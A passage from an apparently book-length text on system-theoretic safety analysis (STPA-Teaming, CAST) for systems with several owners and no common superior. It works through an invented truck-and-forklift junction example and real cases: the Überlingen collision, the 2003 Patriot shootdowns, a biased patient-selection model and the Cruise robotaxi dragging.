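Kopeikin (2024), in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, gives such a procedure as part of a method he calls STPA-Teaming. Its basic unit is the unsafe combination of control actions, a set of commands that two or more controllers give or withhold and that together cause a hazard in some context. Each command may be harmless alone. The procedure covers gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority.

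A gap corresponds roughly to Leplat's boundary area, where nobody gives a command the situation requires, and an overlap to his overlap area. Transfers need separate attention because authority can be properly assigned before and after a handover but not during it, as when the hauler has left one controller and not yet reached the next. A mismatch can arise when the parties have different views of who is in charge, as when the Norwegian student took an order for a suggestion.

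The analyst begins with a table of every combination of commands the controllers can give. If two controllers can each give two commands, such as "brake" and "turn", each controller has four options: neither command, only "brake", only "turn", or both. The table therefore has 4 × 4 = 16 rows, and for each row the analyst looks for a context in which that combination would be hazardous.

Order and duration need a further table, in which Kopeikin and colleagues compare the start and end of one controller's command with those of the other's. In a typical row, the first controller starts its command before the second has ended a different one. Two controllers and two commands give eight such rows in which the first controller's event comes first. In an earlier drone study that they cite, a program drew up plans for a fleet and a human operator approved them. The operator might approve a plan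 too late for it to serve the mission, possibly because the program revised its plans so often that the operator was always reviewing a new one. That delay comes from the combined timing of both controllers, so telling the operator to hurry would not solve it.

The tables grow quickly. If each of *n* controllers can behave in *k* ways, there are *k*ⁿ combinations. A controller with *m* commands that it can give or withhold can behave in 2ᵐ ways, so *n* such controllers have 2ᵐⁿ combinations. Three controllers with two commands each have 64. Five controllers with three commands each have 32,768, which is too many for anyone to review carefully, even before the analyst considers timing or context.

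Kopeikin limits the growth with an algorithm that uses abstraction and automates part of the search. Abstraction groups combinations that matter in the same way, so the analyst can judge the groups first and look inside only those that need it. For example, suppose five identical trucks approach a junction with room for one. Each can proceed or yield, so there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but for safety the analyst first needs to know only how many trucks proceed. In one combination none does, in five exactly one does, and in the other 26 at least two do. The analyst can therefore judge three groups instead of 32 combinations. With 20 trucks there would be over a million combinations but still only three groups.

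This abstraction works only if the trucks are interchangeable. If one truck takes longer to stop, "exactly one truck proceeds" no longer describes a single situation, because that truck may still be rolling when the other enters. Trucks from different owners are likely to differ in such ways, and an analyst who works for one owner may not know how. Abstraction is therefore riskier for multi-owner systems, which also need it most because they have so many combinations to analyze.

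In the last step, the analyst explains how each unsafe combination on the list could occur, looking first for causes inside each controller, then for causes connected with the nine dynamics, and then for any others. For a gap in authority, the analyst asks whether a handover was under way, whether the link had dropped, and whether each controller's model of the other was right. Kopeikin tried the method on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had not listed.

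### A truck and a forklift at a junction

In an invented example, company A runs a driverless truck in a warehouse and company B runs a driverless forklift. Their paths cross at a junction. When the forklift needs to cross, B's system sends a message claiming the junction, and the truck must then stop before entering it. B's system may claim the junction whenever the truck is at least 10 metres away.

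The truck travels at 5 metres per second and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, which is 25 ÷ 5 = 5 metres. The truck keeps moving at full speed until the message arrives. A's engineers assumed a delay of 0.5 seconds, in which the truck covers 2.5 metres. The total stopping distance is then 7.5 metres, leaving 2.5 metres to spare. The truck passed their test with a simulated message at that delay.

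B's engineers worked to a specification that allowed two seconds for delivering a claim. Their system took 1.5 seconds, so it passed too. The truck travels 7.5 metres in that time, which increases its stopping distance to 12.5 metres. When the two machines meet, the truck starts braking 2.5 metres before the junction. It enters the junction about 2.1 seconds after the claim, still moving at about 3.5 metres per second (13 kilometres an hour), and stops 2.5 metres inside. Whether it hits the forklift depends on where the forklift is by then.

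Neither machine has a component fault. The message arrived complete and correct, and each machine responded to it as specified, but the two still failed to coordinate. For 1.5 seconds, the truck's process model showed the junction as free, while the forklift's showed the truck as already stopping.

With *v* for the truck's speed, *a* for its deceleration and *T* for the delay, the safety constraint is

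*vT* + *v*² ÷ 2*a* ≤ 10 metres.

Company A controls *v* and *a*, and company B controls *T*. At the truck's current speed, the constraint holds only if the message takes no more than one second. B could speed up its system to meet this limit, or A could slow the truck to about 4.25 metres per second and accept the longer delay. Either change would be enough, so each company can reasonably say that the other should act, which puts the constraint in a boundary area.

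The limit on *T* can also change. If worn tyres reduce the truck's deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, the braking distance rises to 6.25 metres and the longest safe delay falls to 0.75 seconds. Whether B's message system is fast enough then depends on A's maintenance schedule, and B may not know that the tyres are worn.

A table of combinations would be a natural next step. Each machine can proceed or yield, which gives four cases.

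| | Forklift proceeds | Forklift yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Truck proceeds** | Both enter and may collide | Truck crosses safely |
| **Truck yields** | Forklift crosses safely, if the truck stops in time | Neither crosses |

Whether "proceed" is safe for one machine depends on what the other machine chooses. A rule that governs only the truck would have to either forbid it from ever crossing or rely on what the forklift does.

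The accident in the example belongs in the bottom left cell, not the top left, because the forklift proceeded and the truck yielded. A hurried analyst might mark that cell safe, but the truck yielded too late. To find this problem, the analyst needs the second kind of table, with a row in which the forklift starts to cross before the truck has finished stopping. A lost message would lead to the top left cell, because the truck would not know that it had to yield.

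B could have the forklift wait for the truck to confirm that it has stopped. A late message would then delay the forklift but would not cause a collision. But if the confirmation gets lost, the truck waits for the forklift to cross while the forklift waits for the confirmation, and both stand still, as in the bottom right cell. The two machines could then be blocking a fire exit. If each stops waiting after the same fixed pause, they may both enter at once.

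Baumgart and Punnekkat list deadlock of this kind as one of three problems that call for more than a list of commands. Another is inconsistency between the machines' information about the overall state, such as during the 1.5 seconds when the truck and the forklift each operated as if it had the junction. The third is that a machine may no longer be able to reach a safe state. The truck's safe state is standing outside the junction, which it cannot reach once it is less than 5 metres away at full speed. Baumgart and Punnekkat propose adding models of each machine's states to STPA, for example as Petri nets, which are diagrams of states and transitions that a computer can search for deadlocks and unreachable states. In a quarry with one integrator, somebody can build that model, but for the warehouse A and B would each have to supply half of it.

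They would also have to choose a tie-break, such as a rule that the truck always restarts last. Almost any rule would work as long as both machines follow it.

### Can a hierarchy describe a system with no one at the top?

No one in the example can command both A and B, which raises a doubt about the whole method. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a paper on the risk of people losing control of AI systems, and the Finnish research institute VTT both describe the control structure as a hierarchy, and VTT places elements with more power to command nearer the top. But in what Maier called collaborative and virtual systems, no one can command the whole system.

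An analyst who draws such a system seems to have two bad options. One is to put a controller at the top anyway and show it with powers it does not have. The other is to draw a separate hierarchy for each owner, which leaves the interaction that hurts people out of both.

Kopeikin and colleagues add lateral links to the control structure, so it can show peers without putting one in charge of the other. Their example is ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. The diagram has air traffic controllers at the top and two aircraft below them, each with its crew and its own ACAS X unit. Vertical lines show command within each aircraft, and a lateral line shows coordination between the two units. This answers the objection as far as drawing is concerned, but ACAS X is a fairly easy case because both units belong to one coordinated design and there are air traffic controllers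 above them.

Where owners have no common superior, an agreement between them can serve some of the same functions. *ATC Unit Coordination* notes that units in the same air traffic centre or company most often follow a common manual, while units of different centres or companies rely especially on letters of agreement. Both set out the standard procedures for transferring flights. An analyst can therefore draw the letter of agreement as a constraint on both units, in place of the manual that a common employer would write.

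A letter or contract is not a controller, because it has no way to detect a breach. Ashby's four conditions for a controller are a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process and a way to find out its state. Suppose A and B sign a contract that claims must arrive within one second, which supplies the goal. If neither company measures the delay, there is no feedback, and the contract will not prevent the accident when B's system slows down. If A measures the delay but has no power over B beyond complaining, A can still slow its own truck. The analyst should therefore draw the people or programs that measure and act as the controllers, and the contract as the rule they enforce.

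The same check applies to bodies further up. The standards body for the Internet can publish a rule but cannot compel anyone to follow it, so it has a goal but little means of acting on it. A regulator may have strong powers but learn about message delays only from accident reports, months too late to help in the forklift case. The warehouse owner may be better placed than either, because it can make a measured delay of under a second a condition of entry and turn away any machine that exceeds it. An analyst who adds a regulator above A and B without checking what the law allows it to do may hide the gap that the analysis was meant to find. Leaving that place in the diagram empty would be more accurate, and the missing controller should be reported as a finding.

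Peers that meet in the field are harder to accommodate. When the truck's designers draw their control structure, they may not know who will be using the junction next year. They can draw a generic neighbour, "any machine that may claim the junction", and record their assumptions about it. This helps if the neighbour cooperates and somebody checks the assumptions when it arrives. But Kopeikin and colleagues' scheme includes cooperation between controllers as a dimension that can vary, and separate owners can have reasons not to cooperate. A firm paid by the pallet could have its forklift claim the junction early and hold it for too long. If A cannot rely on its neighbours at all, the constraint has to depend only on things that A controls, for instance by having the truck approach slowly enough to stop for whatever its own sensors detect. The truck then needs no coordination to avoid hitting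 the forklift, but it will spend more of the day moving slowly.

The reply to the objection is therefore right that a control structure can represent peers, contracts and missing authority. But the analyst still has to obtain the facts from companies that have no obligation to explain their systems to each other. For the junction, A would need to know the longest delay that B's system can cause and to be warned before that figure changes, though it would not need to see B's code. B has no duty to provide the figure or the warning unless a contract, the warehouse's owner or a regulator requires it.

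## What did the Überlingen collision and the Patriot shootdowns show?

The truck and forklift example is invented, but investigators have documented similar failures between real organisations. On 1 July 2002 a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British bomber and a US Navy fighter, killing three people. In both cases an automatic system judged the danger, but people still flew the aircraft and authorised the missiles. The cases are therefore direct evidence about divided control, but bear only indirectly on machines that act alone.

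### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

The passenger jet, a Tupolev 154, was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona for a Russian airline. The cargo jet, a Boeing 757 with two pilots, was flying from Bergamo to Brussels for an operator based in Bahrain. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from the German investigation agency BFU, Germany had delegated the airspace to the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide, so one controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft.

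Each aircraft also carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works without ground equipment. A TCAS unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radio devices that reply with the aircraft's altitude. It uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance, direction and closing speed, and every second it predicts when that aircraft will be closest. At cruising height, it issues a spoken alert, "traffic, traffic", 48 seconds before that moment. The alert only prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, if the two aircraft would pass too close vertically, the unit issues a resolution advisory, a command to climb or descend, normally at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilots have about five seconds to start the manoeuvre.

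If both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate the advisories by radio so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. TCAS also has the kind of tie-break the truck and forklift needed. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address switches.

The recorded data from Überlingen closely match the design. In the 14 seconds before the advisories, the distance between the aircraft fell from 9.94 to 7.11 nautical miles, or about 0.2 nautical miles per second. At that rate they would have met about 35 seconds later, and they collided 36 seconds after the advisories.

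### The last fifty seconds

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS issues a traffic alert in both aircraft |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's pilot pushes the controls forward to descend |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's pilot switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
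| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Three seconds after the advisory, a copilot on the Tupolev pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. At 21:35:02 the pilot pulled back on the controls and the descent stopped getting steeper. One second later the controller repeated his order to descend, and the pilot pushed forward again. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left.

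Both aircraft started at about 36,000 feet and had descended about 1,100 feet when they collided. If either had stayed level while the other descended, they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. The controller's order to the Tupolev and the TCAS command to the Boeing were therefore an unsafe combination in Kopeikin's sense, because each would have been safe without the other. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the two TCAS commands would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

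### Which command came first

The Tupolev's altitude was an overlap area, since the controller and TCAS could both command it. The crew had no consistent rule for choosing between them. One document from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, said that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory. Another let the captain use his own judgement to resolve a conflict. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but also required pilots to follow its advisories.

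The Tupolev's manual was no clearer. It described looking out of the window and following the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid, but elsewhere it prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory. But a leaflet from the European aviation authorities recommended that a pilot who received conflicting instructions from TCAS and the controller follow TCAS. The Boeing's operator likewise told its crews never to manoeuvre against an advisory.

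Russia also had a national rule for two aircraft converging at the same height. A pilot who saw the other aircraft on the left was to descend, and one who saw it on the right was to climb. The rule would have had the Tupolev descend and the Boeing climb over Überlingen, the reverse of what TCAS commanded. It may not have applied in German airspace, but a Russian crew had reason to know it.

The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator, because their airline had no simulator equipped with it. The airline reported that they had never received a real TCAS alert. The BFU concluded that the aviation authorities had not properly integrated TCAS into the rest of the aviation system, and that the rules were incomplete and partly contradictory.

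### What the controllers knew and could do

The Zurich controller did not know that TCAS had issued any commands. The equipment could send its advisories to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated this function. The controller therefore depended on radio reports from the pilots and on a radar picture that refreshed every 12 seconds.

ICAO's rules made this lack of feedback more serious. Once an aircraft left its assigned height to follow an advisory, the controller was no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. The Boeing left its assigned height about two seconds after its advisory. The controller was forbidden to interfere with the manoeuvre only once the pilot had reported it, and the Boeing's crew reported it 21 seconds after leaving that height. In the meantime, the controller repeated an order based on a process model in which the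 Boeing was still level.

Much of the equipment that might have warned the controller earlier was out of use. Technicians changing the centre's computers that night had put the radar into a fallback mode that gave no visual warning of converging aircraft, and had switched off the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The backup telephone system then developed a fault, and the controller tried seven times to call Friedrichshafen airport about a delayed Airbus. He was guiding that Airbus on another frequency from a second desk, and moving back and forth between the desks. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The centre's computer issued an audible warning 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it, and later checks found no fault in the alarm.

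Controllers at the German centre in Karlsruhe had an alert more than two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich eleven times. In theory they could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller in Zurich before acting outside their own area, and they could not reach him. Only he had authority over the aircraft, and he had not yet noticed the danger.

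According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly. Skyguide could have kept a second controller at work and told the neighbouring centres about the telephones if it had been better managed, but it could not have settled what a Russian crew should do when TCAS contradicted a controller.

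### What each account of Überlingen finds

A component-fault account would list the broken backup telephone, the controller's late order and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against its TCAS command. An analyst using Reason's model could add the missing second controller and the computer work as latent failures. Investigators found no relevant technical defect in either aircraft, and both TCAS units issued their commands as designed.

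The control-structure account explains why these failures were enough to cause a collision. Two controllers could command the same aircraft without an agreed priority, TCAS commands did not reach the ground, and the people in Karlsruhe had no permitted way to act on what they knew. Repairing the telephone would have fixed only part of the third problem. A list of faulty components would omit the first two, which lie in the relations between organisations.

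The BFU, however, reached these findings without STAMP. Ordinary investigators can explain an accident in terms of control by looking at rules and management. *Final Report*, a later review of the BFU investigation, used charts of events and their causal factors to extend the inquiry to the controller's dealings with the crews and neighbouring centres. Event-based methods can therefore also reveal relations between organisations, if the analyst looks for them.

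### An earlier near miss and the later changes

Conflicting instructions from TCAS and a controller had nearly caused a collision before Überlingen. On 31 January 2001, a Japanese controller confused the flight numbers of two Japan Airlines jets and told the wrong one to descend. TCAS instructed that jet to climb and the other to descend. The first jet's captain followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. He dived at the last moment to avoid the other jet, injuring about 100 people on his own.

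In 2003, after Überlingen, ICAO required pilots to follow a collision-avoidance advisory even when it contradicts a controller. If the captain's choice was at fault, the remedy is better pilot training, but if the flaw was the lack of a rule on whether the advisory or the controller took priority, ICAO had to change the rules for every airline.

The software changed more slowly. TCAS could already reverse its commands when circumstances changed, but it did not do so at Überlingen, even though both aircraft were descending. Engineers had developed an improvement before the accident. In Eurocontrol's simulation, TCAS with this change issued a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it. TCAS version 7.1 later included improved reversal logic, and European regulators required airliners to use that version from December 2015, more than 13 years after the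 collision.

Pilots can still obey a controller over TCAS despite a clear rule against it. According to Swiss investigators' findings reposted on a pilots' forum (Squawk7777, 2013), one crew in a near collision close to Bern in 2011 followed TCAS at first and then obeyed the controller instead. The aircraft passed within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

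Patriot is a ground-based system. Its radar and computer track and classify flying objects, and its missiles shoot them down. In Iraq its main task was to stop ballistic missiles, but batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

On 22 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The RAF inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought that narrower criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have, would have been more appropriate.

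The battery also sent the aircraft an identification signal. Friendly aircraft carry a device called IFF (identification friend or foe) that replies to coded signals, but the Tornado did not reply. The inquiry concluded that its IFF had a fault, most likely a type of power failure that may give no cockpit warning. The navigator had checked the switches, and ground staff had tested the encrypted mode before the flight.

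All the coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, but the battery did not have the codes for it. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Having them could have helped only if the Tornado's device could still reply in that mode, which is doubtful if it had lost all power.

The battery was poorly connected because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a nearby battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Its crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired under the rules for self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

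Unlike Überlingen, this accident centred on a component fault. The inquiry found that a reply from the encrypted IFF would have prevented the shootdown, so a component-fault account rightly begins with the IFF's failure to reply. It would also include the missing codes and communications equipment. But the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

The control structure explains why one silent IFF device was enough to lead to the shootdown. An American-led air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defence, while a land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the US Army's ground-based air defence units. Liaison staff connected the two, but the published procedures for returning aircraft did not account for where the batteries were or where their missiles could reach. The Tornado's crew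 followed those procedures and flew into danger. There was a separate procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

The remedies matched both accounts. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, which would correct the component. He also recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off. This would create feedback between the aircraft and the people on the ground and reveal a fault whatever its cause.

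### Two batteries and a Navy fighter

On 2 April 2003, eleven days after the Tornado's loss, Patriot missiles hit an F/A-18 Hornet returning to its aircraft carrier. This time the units were communicating. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the fighter for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and judged that the supposed missile was heading towards it. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

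The second battery's report added little to the first if both batteries' software interpreted the flight path in the same way, even though reports from separate batteries appeared to be independent evidence. The public summary of the investigation did not explain why either battery misidentified the aircraft, so the cause of the agreement remains uncertain. The units shared a process model, which is normally a sign of good coordination, but here the model was wrong.

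A component-fault account can record the wrong classifications. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, although the summary gave no details. An analyst has to examine the connections between the units to explain why the error grew stronger as it passed between them. The useful remedy would be a source that could contradict the classification, such as the fighter's own carrier or a different type of sensor. A common superior could have required this because the Army and the Navy belonged to one country, whereas separate owners would have had to agree on it.

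### Trusting the computer

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that Patriot's operation in Iraq was largely automatic and that its operators had learnt to trust the software, an approach suited to a heavy missile attack. John Hawley, writing for the American think tank CNAS (2017), reports that an engineer at Patriot's main contractor told him the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American ballistic missile defence system from the 1970s. Once someone authorised Safeguard to engage, its computer carried out most of the remaining steps.

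Over Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. When friendly flights so greatly outnumber missiles, even a very low error rate can make a large share of alarms false. If the system recognised all nine missiles and mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms, almost a third of the total. In fact, two of the eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

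Patriot's operating method was still suited to heavy missile attack, even though most of what the radar could see was friendly. Leplat calls this asynchronous evolution. The Defense Science Board also found that the encrypted identification friend-or-foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board could not explain why nobody had provided a lasting fix. It said a battery could be "very much alone" because the major American air defence systems did not routinely combine their information.

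### CAST-Coordination on a Patriot shootdown

Johnson's CAST-Coordination extends CAST with steps for examining how flawed coordination influenced an accident. The analyst asks what each decision-maker did wrong and what each needed from the others.

The Tornado's route and the battery's decision to fire were interdependent. The safest way home depended on where the batteries were, and the battery could fire safely only if its crew knew where friendly aircraft would be. The planners and the battery crew could each follow their own instructions and still produce a shootdown. Analyzing their coordination would therefore mean identifying who was supposed to exchange this information, and who could change the route or restrict firing if the exchange failed.

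Johnson compared the results of his Patriot case study with the official investigation reports and concluded that the method had advantages in identifying influences on the accident and in generating recommendations. The abstract of his thesis identifies the case only by its year, 2003, and gives no counts of additional findings. It therefore supports the general claim that the method can add to official reports, but doesn't show whether what it added concerned the Tornado or the Hornet. In a separate MIT thesis, McCarthy analyzed the Tornado shootdown using STAMP without this extension.

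Johnson's comparison is encouraging, but Johnson developed the new method and tested it on an accident that others had already investigated. Also, the Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the US military released only a summary of the Hornet investigation. Findings that appear new could therefore be ones the original investigators made but did not publish.

### People in both loops

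At Überlingen, TCAS had better information than the air traffic controller, but the Tupolev crew followed the controller. In Iraq, the Patriot computer misclassified the Tornado, and the Patriot crew accepted the classification. A general rule to trust the machine would have helped at Überlingen but would not have prevented the Tornado shootdown.

The authorities therefore responded in opposite ways. ICAO told pilots to obey TCAS over a controller, and the Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control in Patriot batteries. Both recommendations make sense because the people and machines had different information. TCAS recalculated the danger every second, while the Zurich controller's radar picture could be 12 seconds old and did not include the TCAS advisories. In Iraq, the people who planned the flights knew that friendly aircraft would be returning, but the battery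 had a poor link to those planners.

More human control therefore protects people only if the operator can get information that the computer does not have. A Patriot operator who sees only the computer's missile symbol and has a minute to act has little basis for overruling it. With a working link to the air operations centre, the operator might have learnt that a pair of Tornados was due home and held fire.

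## How is an accident investigated when no party sees the whole system?

The German investigators at Überlingen could examine both aircraft's recorders and the Swiss controllers' radar data, because international rules make the country where an airliner crashes responsible for the inquiry and require the other countries involved to help. After an accident on a city street or a computer network, there may be nobody with a similar right to see every party's records. Each firm can read its own machine's logs, but all it knows about the other firm's machine is what its own machine's sensors recorded.

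Leveson's investigation method, CAST, gives investigators an orderly way to establish what each party controlled and knew, and which records would answer the remaining questions, though it cannot produce the missing logs.

### The five steps of CAST

Leveson set out the method in her *CAST Handbook* (2019). An online summary of the handbook, ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, lists five steps.

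Investigators first assemble basic information. As in STPA, they set the system's boundary and name the loss, the hazard and the safety constraints. They also examine the physical equipment and list the events without conclusions or blame, noting questions to answer later. For example, they would write "An alarm sounded in the Zurich control room 32 seconds before the collision and nobody responded" rather than "The controller ignored the alarm", which is a conclusion. They would then note the question of whether anyone could hear the alarm.

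In the second step, investigators model the control structure that existed for this type of hazard. If someone carried out an STPA during design, much of this work is already done. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out that a CAST investigation could start quickly from the same diagrams and unsafe control actions. The STPA should in theory include the accident scenario. If it does not, the analysts missed it or the system changed after they finished. If it does, the designers probably never put an effective control in place.

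In the third step, investigators examine each component in turn. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call for them to record the component's safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the contextual reasons for its behaviour, and the flaws in its process model. Investigators also have to explain why the people involved thought they were doing the right thing at the time. Phrases such as "should have" and "if only" in a draft suggest that the writer is judging with hindsight.

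This question applies to designers as well as operators. Leveson used CAST to analyze the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands for a European benchmarking exercise (*CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*). Leveson (2026) notes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that the plant's control software had features that made the reaction harder for the operators to control, and that the designers had included them on purpose. An investigator has to find out why the designers included such features before recommending their removal.

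A case from American health care shows how the answers can change the remedy. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) examines a machine-learning model that chose patients for a care programme with few places. Its developers had trained it to predict costs, as a stand-in for medical need, from past insurance claims. Hospitals automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile of risk and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. Some groups use fewer medical services than they need, so the model underestimated how ill they were, and the Black patients enrolled were significantly sicker than the white patients.

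The engineers had no better measure of need and knew little about the social context. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that they were explicitly concerned about bias. The administrators approved a model they could not inspect and got no feedback on how it performed. The doctors trusted the model, and showed a similar bias when they assigned patients themselves. Their bias undermines the obvious remedy of giving doctors the final decision, which Walsh and Schulker say would work only if the doctors did not share the model's bias. Their analysis starts from an entry in a public incident database, so its explanations of what people were thinking are weaker evidence than interviews would be.

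In the fourth step, investigators look for flaws in the control structure as a whole, such as poor coordination, economic pressure, or unreviewed changes. Leveson distinguishes three levels of causes: the events, the conditions that directly produced them, and the systemic factors that allowed those conditions. Correcting the systemic factors prevents the most losses because they recur across an organisation or industry, while the events are usually unique to one accident.

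The fifth step is to recommend changes, assign someone to carry out each one, and set up feedback to check whether the changes worked. This is a management task when one firm owns the whole system, but when there are several owners, investigators may make a sound recommendation that no single organisation can carry out.

### The impact and the dragging

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, which was owned mostly by General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour and left her severely injured. The Nissan's driver fled.

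Most of the public detail comes from a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, drew on both in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

The impact and the dragging violated different safety constraints. The impact violated the constraint that a vehicle must be able to stop before hitting someone who enters its path. The Nissan's driver, the pedestrian and Cruise's software all affected whether the robotaxi could do that, and Cruise controlled only the software. Even so, Koopman lists a robotaxi's response to a nearby mishap among the lessons for designers, because a car can slow down when someone is in danger in the next lane.

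The second constraint is that a vehicle must not move after a collision until its controller has established that nobody is underneath or against it. Only Cruise could enforce this constraint, and the other driver had no part in violating it.

Exponent found that the taxi's software had classified the collision as a side impact. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Its process model therefore represented a minor collision with nobody nearby. The designers wanted the car to pull over in that situation and reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a stopped state that is supposed to be the safest available.

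The designers had an understandable reason for this rule, since a car stopped in traffic may cause another crash or block an ambulance. San Francisco officials had complained for months about robotaxis obstructing streets and emergency vehicles. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a press report that regulators told Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023 after a separate crash. A CAST investigator would ask the designers whether such complaints influenced the rule. The rule depended on the car correctly identifying what it had hit, which the designers had not ensured.

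Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change how the software responded after a collision. The accident would not have happened without the Nissan, so investigators could have treated its driver as the cause and closed the case without this change.

### What reached the regulators

The second accident was, in effect, a failure of feedback. Cruise's remote assistance staff, who worked for a contractor, seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Koopman notes that Cruise's crisis response team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. CAST interviews would establish whether the staff knew whom to tell and whether they assumed Cruise already had the video.

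More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October, according to Quinn Emanuel. Cruise's leaders were concentrating on correcting press reports that blamed their car for the first impact, so they must have thought a video showing the Nissan hitting the pedestrian first was the most important thing to communicate. In several meetings, staff played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging. A poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it.

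Three regulators had strong powers over Cruise but depended on it for the facts. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether Cruise could run driverless cars, and the state's Public Utilities Commission decided whether it could carry passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, could order recalls and required crash reports. An official who had just seen a company present its own crash video had little reason to suspect that the most serious part was missing.

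The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video on 3 October. If the DMV's account is right, communication between regulators made up for a failure in communication between the company and the state. Nobody had designed communication between regulators as a safeguard, so it could easily have failed.

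General Motors was above Cruise in the control structure. It funded Cruise and influenced appointments, which gave it authority over how quickly Cruise expanded, and it had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. But its knowledge of the cars' behaviour also came largely through Cruise. A CAST analysis would need to establish what General Motors' directors had asked about collisions before October 2023, and what answers they received.

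The authorities then imposed these sanctions.

| Authority | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million civil penalty and a corrective action plan |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement |

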